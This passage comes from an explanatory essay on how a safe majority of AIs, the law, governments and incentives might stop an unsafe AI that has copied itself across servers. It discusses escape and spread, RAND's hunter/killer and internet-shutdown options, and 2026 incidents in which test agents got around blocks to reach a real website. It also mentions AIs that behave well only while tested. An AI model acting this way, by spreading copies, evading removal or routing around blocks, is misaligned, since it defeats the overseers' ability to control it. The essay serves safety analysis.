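| Sovereign | Exercise the powers of a state, or closely advise its leader | The constitution; perhaps the need for a democratic mandate |

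Suppose the AI in the earlier pathogen example has copied itself to several servers. A security company's AI can delete the copy on a client's server. If another copy is on a non-client's server in the same country, the company has to ask the owner or call the police. If a third is abroad, the police need another government's help. If that government refuses, only the army or a security service could still act, and doing so could start a conflict.

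The unsafe AI has none of these limits. It can use any machine it manages to break into and hire people with stolen money. It might also gain power legally, by persuading people to give it control, and then the police would have no grounds to act.

Stopping an unsafe AI is much easier if its owner consents, because owners can switch off their own AIs. But some owners will refuse. They may not believe the AI is dangerous, or they may want it to take over because they think it would run the world better.

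A safe AI that broke into a stranger's server to delete an unsafe one could be committing an offence under existing law. Australia, for example, prohibits computer intrusion and making or distributing malicious software, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. After the Medicare incident, the Australian government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether the law still suits a world with capable AI. Even when an AI has plainly broken into a system, the law is unsettled because it is unclear who, if anyone, intended the intrusion.

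The United States' Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also forbids unauthorised access, with an exception for authorised law enforcement and intelligence work. The police can use that exception on a large scale. In April 2021, the Justice Department announced that a court had let the FBI delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers without first asking the owners. The FBI didn't fix the flaw the hackers had used or look for other malicious programs. Something similar could work against copies of an unsafe AI, but only within the United States and only as fast as a judge could approve it.

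Obeying the law also brings advantages, which is the best reply to this worry. A lawful defender can have money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities, and it can ask for help openly. Most owners of infected machines would be glad to remove the intruder, and they may not need a warrant to do so, just as the Australian agency didn't need one to repair its own website.

Suppose an unsafe AI has copies on 10,000 machines. The owners of 9,500 agree to remove them within a day, courts authorise the removal of another 400, and the last 100 are in countries that refuse to help. The AI has lost 99 per cent of its computing power and would have to double what remains between six and seven times to recover. Lawful action has nearly defeated it if it needs to grow before it can do serious harm, but not if it can carry out an attack from any one of the 100 machines it has left.

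Safe AIs could write to all 10,000 owners at once in their own languages, prepare the evidence for each court and answer a judge's questions at any hour. Governments could also pass laws that let defensive AIs enter private machines in an emergency. But that power would threaten the people it was meant to protect, and voters who didn't believe in the danger would probably resist it. A defensive AI that broke the law instead could provoke a backlash, and the more powerful the AI, the worse the backlash would be. An AI that acted as a sovereign would face the fewest legal obstacles, but it would be the hardest to remove if it turned out to be unsafe.

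### Stopping an AI that has spread

If an unsafe AI runs in one known data centre, someone can cut the power. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer considers a much worse situation, in which the AI has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. He looks for methods that the United States could use alone, quickly and everywhere. He examines specialised AIs, an internet shutdown and electromagnetic pulses, and finds none of them reliable.

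He describes two kinds of specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI on infected machines and remove it. This is a serious version of LeCun's joke about a narrow AI whose only skill is destroying a malevolent one.

The vermin would have to adapt faster than a capable opponent could wipe them out. People would also want a way to switch them off afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first. The hunter/killer AI has a more basic problem, because it must be independent enough to beat an unrestrained opponent and yet stay under human control. Vermeer thinks no AI may be able to do both.

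Governments could give the hunter/killer AI whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to get its computing power by breaking into machines, fighting their defences each time. Vermeer suggests that this advantage could make up for the restraints on the hunter. As in the earlier argument from superior resources, a large majority of computing power would help directly here. Vermeer considers specialised AIs more promising than the other two options, but still highly speculative. They would also have to enter other people's machines all over the world, which no security company or police force is allowed to do.

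The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. One way is for the companies that run the internet's main networks to stop directing traffic. The United States would need control of nearly all of them, and most are probably based elsewhere. Another way is to shut down the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. This might be more feasible, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are American. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

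Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has over a thousand exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some important cables could disrupt most traffic, but the rest would take other routes. A shutdown would also harm hospitals, banks and power companies. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

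The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics below. Nobody knows how much damage it would do to modern equipment. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Each explosion strongly affects only a fairly small area, and Vermeer estimates that reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The pulses would also destroy power and communications that people need for defence, while the AI might recover from shielded machines and backups.

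Vermeer suggests that governments could use specialised AIs first, then restrict the internet, and keep an electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. He concludes that even this combination might fail, and that prevention and advance planning matter more. His conclusion applies to an AI that has already spread around the world. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting a data centre's power. Those are much more practical early on, so taking months to notice the AI does even more harm.

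An AI can't spread instantly, however capable it is. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence would be bound by the limits of computation and physics. Sending a model that fills 1.4 terabytes, as Kimi K3 might, takes about 31 hours over a 100-megabit home connection and about 19 minutes over a 10-gigabit link between data centres. Defenders could therefore slow such an AI considerably by guarding the large data centres, even if they couldn't watch every home computer.

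### Deterrence between states

Governments may also try to stop a dangerous AI before anyone finishes building it. The plan that Toner proposed an alternative to is part of a wider strategy that includes deterrence by sabotage. If one country seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would threaten to disable the project, by cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. This threat is meant to deter every country from trying to get far ahead alone. The strategy's name for this, "mutual assured AI malfunction", recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

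Such threats could discourage a reckless national project, which needs large data centres that rivals can find. They would do little against a small group running an open-weight model, or an AI that had already escaped and had no home country to threaten.

Deterrence also requires a government to know what its rival is building and how close it is to finishing, and to attribute sabotage correctly. Training runs can fail for ordinary reasons, and a country that mistook such a failure for sabotage might retaliate against a rival that had done nothing. Safe AIs could help by inspecting each side's projects and investigating suspicious failures, if both governments trusted them.

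Sabotage could also weaken the safe majority, because the same data centre may train a dangerous model and run the AIs that protect hospitals and banks. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy avoids this problem by relying on resilience instead, but sabotage is less of a deterrent to an industry that can survive it.

### Confirming that no copies remain

In most of the 2026 incidents, the developers or testers could stop the agents by ending their runs, because the models stayed on computers that they or their suppliers controlled. No one had to track down copies of an escaped model. But the incidents show that an attack can easily resume after an incomplete clean-up. CERT-In found that victims who had repaired only some of the damage were attacked again, on a larger scale. It also saw agents in separate operations rediscover and use the same exposed passwords.

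Trajectory Labs had a similar experience. After the first incident, it moved its tests to a copy of Epoch's website. Three days later, some of the agents realised that it was a copy and went back to the real one. When staff blocked their route, an agent found another. A fugitive AI would be harder to keep out than these agents, which were still under the company's control.

A search that finds nothing gives only partial reassurance. Suppose investigators think there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one copy of an unsafe AI has survived, and that a search would find a surviving copy 90 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a copy survives falls to about 9 per cent. A second, independent search that finds nothing reduces it to about 1 per cent. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that a surviving copy is somewhere no search can reach, such as on a disconnected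 drive, the chance that a copy survives never falls much below 5 per cent, however many searches they run.

A copy that isn't running produces no activity to detect, so defenders also have to watch for it to start running again. Safe AIs are well suited to this because they can check for the same signs for years without becoming less attentive. Records of who owns advanced chips would narrow down where a large model could run. Removing every copy the attacker used achieves much less if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download it and start again.

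## How many AIs must be safe, and who would build them that way

Unsafe AIs are easier to track down if few people build them. The hopeful view is that enough developers will build safe ones, but "enough" could be measured in developers, models, running copies or computing power, and safe AIs could be a majority by one measure and a minority by another.

### What to count

In a hypothetical world with 100 AI developers, four large companies have 80 per cent of the computing power and run five models each. The other 96 share the remaining 20 per cent and run one model each. A copy of a large company's model needs four times as much computing power as a copy of a small developer's. Only the four large companies build safe AIs.

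| What people count | Safe share |
|---|---|
| Developers | 4% (4 of 100) |
| Models | 17% (20 of 116) |
| Running copies | 50% |
| Computing power | 80% |

The right way to count AIs depends on the danger. Computing power matters most in a contest for resources or a race to find software flaws. The number of running copies matters when agents vote or when each copy can persuade others. The number of developers matters when a single careless one is enough to cause the harm. This world has 96 developers who might build something dangerous, and more if one of them publishes a model, because everyone who alters the model is in effect another developer.

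The real industry is similarly lopsided, so safe AIs from a few companies could hold most of the computing power even if most developers took no part. Governments can inspect four companies much more easily than 100. But a majority that depends on so few companies is fragile. If one of four equal companies discovered a serious flaw in its AIs, the safe share of computing power would drop from 80 to 60 per cent.

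### Thresholds for agreement and spread

Two mathematical models give definite numbers for how many members of a group have to be sound. The computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published the better-known one in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Several generals surround a city and have to agree on whether to attack, but some are traitors who tell different generals different things. If there are n generals and f traitors, the loyal ones can be sure of agreeing only if

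n ≥ 3f + 1.

A group of 100 can therefore tolerate 33 traitors.

Three generals can't reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders a lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the commander or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. If the commander is loyal, two of the three lieutenants pass on the true order, so each loyal lieutenant can follow the majority. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants compare the orders they received and all reach the same decision.

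This model fits safe AIs with different owners that have to decide together whether to cut off a suspect. However, the theorem guarantees only that a reliable procedure exists, and the agents still have to follow it. The one-third limit also disappears if the generals can sign messages with signatures nobody can forge. Agreement doesn't guarantee good judgement either, since loyal agents with the same blind spot could all agree that a dangerous AI was harmless.

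The other model describes contagion, where a compromised agent hacks or persuades others. Let R be the number of agents that each compromised agent would compromise if none of them resisted. If a share p of agents is resistant, that number falls to R × (1 − p), and the spread dies out if it is below 1. This requires

p > 1 − 1/R.

If R is 5, more than 80 per cent of agents must be resistant. If R is 100, which is conceivable for an AI that can write to thousands of others in an hour, more than 99 per cent must be.

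A population that barely passes the threshold can still suffer a lot of damage. With R at 5 and 82 per cent of agents resistant, one compromised agent leads to an average of ten compromised agents in total, compared with two when 90 per cent are resistant. The model also requires agents to resist infection, which is more than being safe in the ordinary sense. A well-meaning AI that believes whatever other AIs tell it would pass the infection on.

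Neither model covers an AI that can do harm without getting anyone's agreement or making other AIs unsafe, such as one that orders the materials for a pathogen.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Groups of real AI agents fall well short of what the theorem allows. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could settle on a number between 0 and 50. No agent was a traitor or had a stake in which number won, yet only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger of the two models succeeded 67.4 per cent of the time and the smaller one 15.8 per cent. Merely warning the larger model's agents that traitors might be present cut their success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

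The researchers then added one to four traitors to eight honest agents. Up to three traitors is within the theorem's limit, but even one sharply reduced the success rate. The groups mostly failed by running out of time and rarely settled on a wrong answer. Delay could be just as harmful in practice, because if safe AIs had to agree before cutting off an attacker, the attacker could avoid being cut off just by prolonging their discussion.

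Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found a simple remedy for a similar game. They used 15 honest agents running on a small Llama model, along with traitors that tried to stop them from agreeing. With two traitors, the honest agents' success rate varied from 0 to 80 per cent across sets of ten trials. It rose to 100 per cent when an ordinary program removed the highest and lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them. This filter worked even when it was set to expect more traitors than there were. But these traitors proposed extreme numbers and had no information about the filter. A traitor could evade it by proposing moderate numbers. It is also unclear how to discard the extremes when agents propose plans instead of numbers.

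A team's structure affects how much harm one bad member can do. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent in teams of two to five that wrote programs, solved arithmetic problems, translated sentences and judged texts. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in teams where a senior agent compared several answers, 10.5 per cent where agents talked as equals, and 23.7 per cent where each agent passed its work to the next. In the more vulnerable teams, adding an inspector and letting agents challenge one another recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the lost performance. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, and the faulty agents introduced errors but pursued no larger plan.

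A minority can also change what a whole group does by sticking to one choice. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), agents, usually in groups of 24, met in random pairs and scored points whenever both chose the same name. Once everyone had settled on one name, the researchers introduced agents that always used another. The rest switched when these agents made up a large enough share of the group, from 2 to 67 per cent depending on the model and the names. An earlier, comparable experiment with people found a threshold of 25 per cent.

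The threshold can differ greatly between the two directions of a change. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which 3 per cent of agents were enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took over 63 per cent. A small group can sometimes get around a high threshold by first moving everyone to a third word, but fewer than 10 per cent of the routes through one intermediate word took less total effort than the direct change.

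The position of stubborn agents matters as much as their number. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents in a network where a few had many connections and most had few. The median threshold for overturning a convention was 3 per cent when the stubborn agents had the most connections, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they had the fewest. So 97 per cent of agents might fail to protect a convention if the other 3 per cent were the most connected. Defenders might use the same effect by putting reliable AIs in the most connected positions, though regularly reporting wrongdoing takes more effort than choosing a word.

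An agent that restrains others also uses up its own resources, so each agent has a reason to leave the job to the rest. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven agents over 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to add to a common pool, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally. The agents earn the most in total if all contribute, but each earns more by keeping its own tokens. Agents could also join a group in which a member could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

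Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 people contributed in an earlier experiment. Those running on o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, contributed only 5.4, and 69 per cent of their choices counted as free riding. The Llama agents kept cooperation going almost entirely with rewards, punishing about once for every 17 rewards, whereas people had punished more often than they rewarded. Rewards may be enough among agents inclined to cooperate, but mutual oversight needs some agents that will accept a loss to restrain one that isn't.

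In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) had groups of four AI agents share a resource such as a fishery. When all four cooperated, groups running on GPT-5-mini always kept the resource going for 12 rounds. When the researchers gave one agent a plan to exploit the resource, for example by lying or making threats, only a fifth of these groups lasted that long, and the average was six rounds. A cooperative majority of 75 per cent therefore usually failed to protect the resource. Incompetence can do the same damage, since groups running on a much weaker model, Mistral-7B, collapsed even without a defector.

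Better enforcement tools may not be enough. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managing a fishery could write their own laws, and a computer applied the penalties automatically. This helped the group survive when fish were plentiful, but when there weren't enough for everyone, agents wrote laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down.

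Researchers have good reason to be cautious about all these results. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls such simulations "an emerging but still unreliable methodology". One problem is that agents may act out a familiar story instead of responding to the situation. In an experiment that *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) discusses, Claude agents read a description of a shared resource that would run out if they took too much. They held back and let themselves go bankrupt, although in the program no agent's choices affected another's. Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) similarly found that Qwen models kept contributing in the last round of a game, when a selfish player has nothing left to gain by cooperating.

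The percentages shouldn't guide policy, because the agents were mostly small or old models playing simple games with nothing at stake, whereas the attack on Hugging Face involved capable agents and real computers. The experiments are better evidence that no single percentage makes a group safe, since the threshold varied so much with the model, the task and how the agents were connected.

### Why each developer would leave safety to others

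Even if people knew how many safe AIs were enough, developers would still have to give up performance, money or time to make them safe. The protection from safe AIs goes to everyone, including developers that give up nothing. In a simple example with two developers, a developer gives up 3 units to build a safe AI, which gives each of them protection worth 2 units.

| | B builds a safe AI | B doesn't |
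|---|---|---|
| **A builds a safe AI** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A doesn't** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 unit if it doesn't build a safe AI, and the same is true for B. If neither builds one, each gets 0 instead of the 1 they would get if both did. With 100 developers, each would get 197 units if all of them built safe AIs (100 × 2 − 3), but any one of them could get 198 by dropping out. Safe AIs also benefit the public, but the developers don't include that benefit in their calculations.

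The example is too pessimistic about the kind of safety customers will pay for, such as an AI that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files. Mutual oversight is harder to sell because it mostly protects strangers, and some customers won't want an AI that might report them. Competition will therefore probably produce many obedient AIs but too little oversight.

Companies also have more reason to build safe AIs if protection requires a minimum number of them to do so. Suppose at least three of the four large companies must build safe AIs before anyone is protected, and that protection is worth 10 units to each company while building safely costs 3. If two have already agreed, the third gains 7 by joining them. The fourth can then save 3 by staying out, so the companies may argue over which one stays out. This applies only to large developers, since a small one can rarely expect its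 choice to decide the outcome.

### Hendrycks's argument about natural selection

A safe majority might also shrink after it forms. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that natural selection applies to AIs as well as living things, and that it often favours selfish traits. They call a trait selfish if it expands an AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends this. Selection requires variation, a way to pass traits on, and traits that affect how widely their carriers spread. AI development has all three, since companies build different models, copy features of the successful ones and abandon the rest.

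In an example from Dan Hendrycks, some companies tell their AIs not to break the law and others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second group of AIs can do everything the first can and also break the law, so they will generally make more money. Rival companies then have to do the same or lose business. Companies check their AIs carefully at first, but stop after months without a mistake because checking is expensive. AIs that are hard to switch off stay in use longest. Once AIs design their successors, new generations could appear much faster than people can review them. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers succeeded in building unselfish AIs, these would lose out to more selfish ones.

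Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had three recent models write strategies for games in which selfishness benefits individuals but hurts the group. They told the models to serve the group in some cases and themselves in others. In a simulation, 512 users played these strategies against each other and tended to copy whoever had earned more. In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 per cent of users ended up with selfish AIs, depending on the game. On a scale from the worst possible total earnings (0 per cent) to the best (100), the groups scored 4 to 23 per cent.

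Groups of four did much better, scoring from 57 to 91 per cent, and in one game most users kept AIs that served the group. This is probably because a small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperative AIs, which then earn enough for others to copy them. The simulation left out communication, reputations and penalties, so it shows what competition might do if nobody tried to correct it. Willis and colleagues present it as a warning of risks, not a forecast.

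Hendrycks proposes designing AIs' motives carefully, restricting what they can do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation. The first two remedies put whoever adopts them at a disadvantage, so competition could gradually weaken them. Institutions look more promising because they can change which AIs succeed. For example, if banks and cloud companies refused to serve AIs without a responsible owner, AIs would gain less from acting selfishly.

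Companies can select for safe AIs only if they can tell which ones are safe. This weakens a natural objection to Hendrycks, which is that people decide which AIs to copy and could keep only those that accept correction, as farmers bred docile cattle by choosing which animals had calves. A farmer can easily see whether a bull is docile. But if an AI behaves well only while someone is testing it, companies will choose it along with the AIs that really are safe, and may even prefer it if it is cheaper.

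The outcome also depends on how many people come back after trying an unsafe AI. Suppose 90 per cent of customers start with safe AIs, and each year a tenth of safe-AI users switch to cheaper, unsafe ones. If none return, fewer than half of customers will be using safe AIs within six years. If a fifth of unsafe-AI users return each year because of lawsuits or bad experiences, the share using safe AIs settles at two-thirds. Incentives can therefore preserve a safe majority even if some customers keep leaving, but in this example a third of customers still use unsafe AIs.

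### What customers, insurers and laws can change

In the payoff table, a developer would switch to building a safe AI if doing so earned it more than 1 extra unit. Customers could provide this by paying more, but only if they believe the developer's claim that its AI is safe. If they would pay 2 units extra for an AI they knew was safe, but think there is only a 40 per cent chance that the claim is true, they will pay no more than about 0.8 extra. Independent tests that raised their confidence to 80 per cent would increase this to about 1.6. Large customers such as banks and governments can also demand tests before they buy, which an individual can't do.

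Insurers can give developers a financial reason to build safe AIs, even if neither cares about the public. Suppose an unsafe AI has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million in damage, and a safe one has a 0.5 per cent chance. If the developer is liable for the damage, building the safe AI reduces its expected losses by $7.5 million a year. An insurer that can tell safe AIs from unsafe ones could reduce the premium by about as much, so the developer would save money even after spending $5 million a year on safety.

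This works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but a company worth $2 billion can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $200,000 a year. For similar reasons, insurers limit how much they will pay. An irreversible catastrophe might also leave nobody to make a claim.

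Laws can set requirements even if customers and insurers don't. Two laws in force focus on the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The law also protects employees who warn of dangers.

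The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company above the $500 million line. European fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. A large developer might treat California's fine as a cost of doing business, but would hardly treat a European fine that way.

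Both laws focus on how a company manages its own models, and neither requires an AI to report or restrain anyone else's. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. In California it mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and some cases of a model deceiving its developer, so a break-in like the one at Medicare's website might not qualify.

These laws concentrate on the largest models, so they could help to secure a safe majority, measured by computing power, while leaving most developers alone and sparing small companies a lot of paperwork. But a fixed limit becomes less useful as training takes less computation. If better methods halved the calculations needed every nine months, as they once did for image recognition, a capability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take a tenth as many in two and a half years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model well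 below California's limit.

Others are outside the rules from the start. The European law exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also does little about a model that a company keeps for its own research, although California's law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A developer that trains and uses its AI in a country without such rules can ignore both laws, and criminals who alter an open-weight model will ignore them anywhere. Rules for DNA suppliers and cloud companies can still affect some of these people, because they apply to what an unsafe AI needs, whoever built it.
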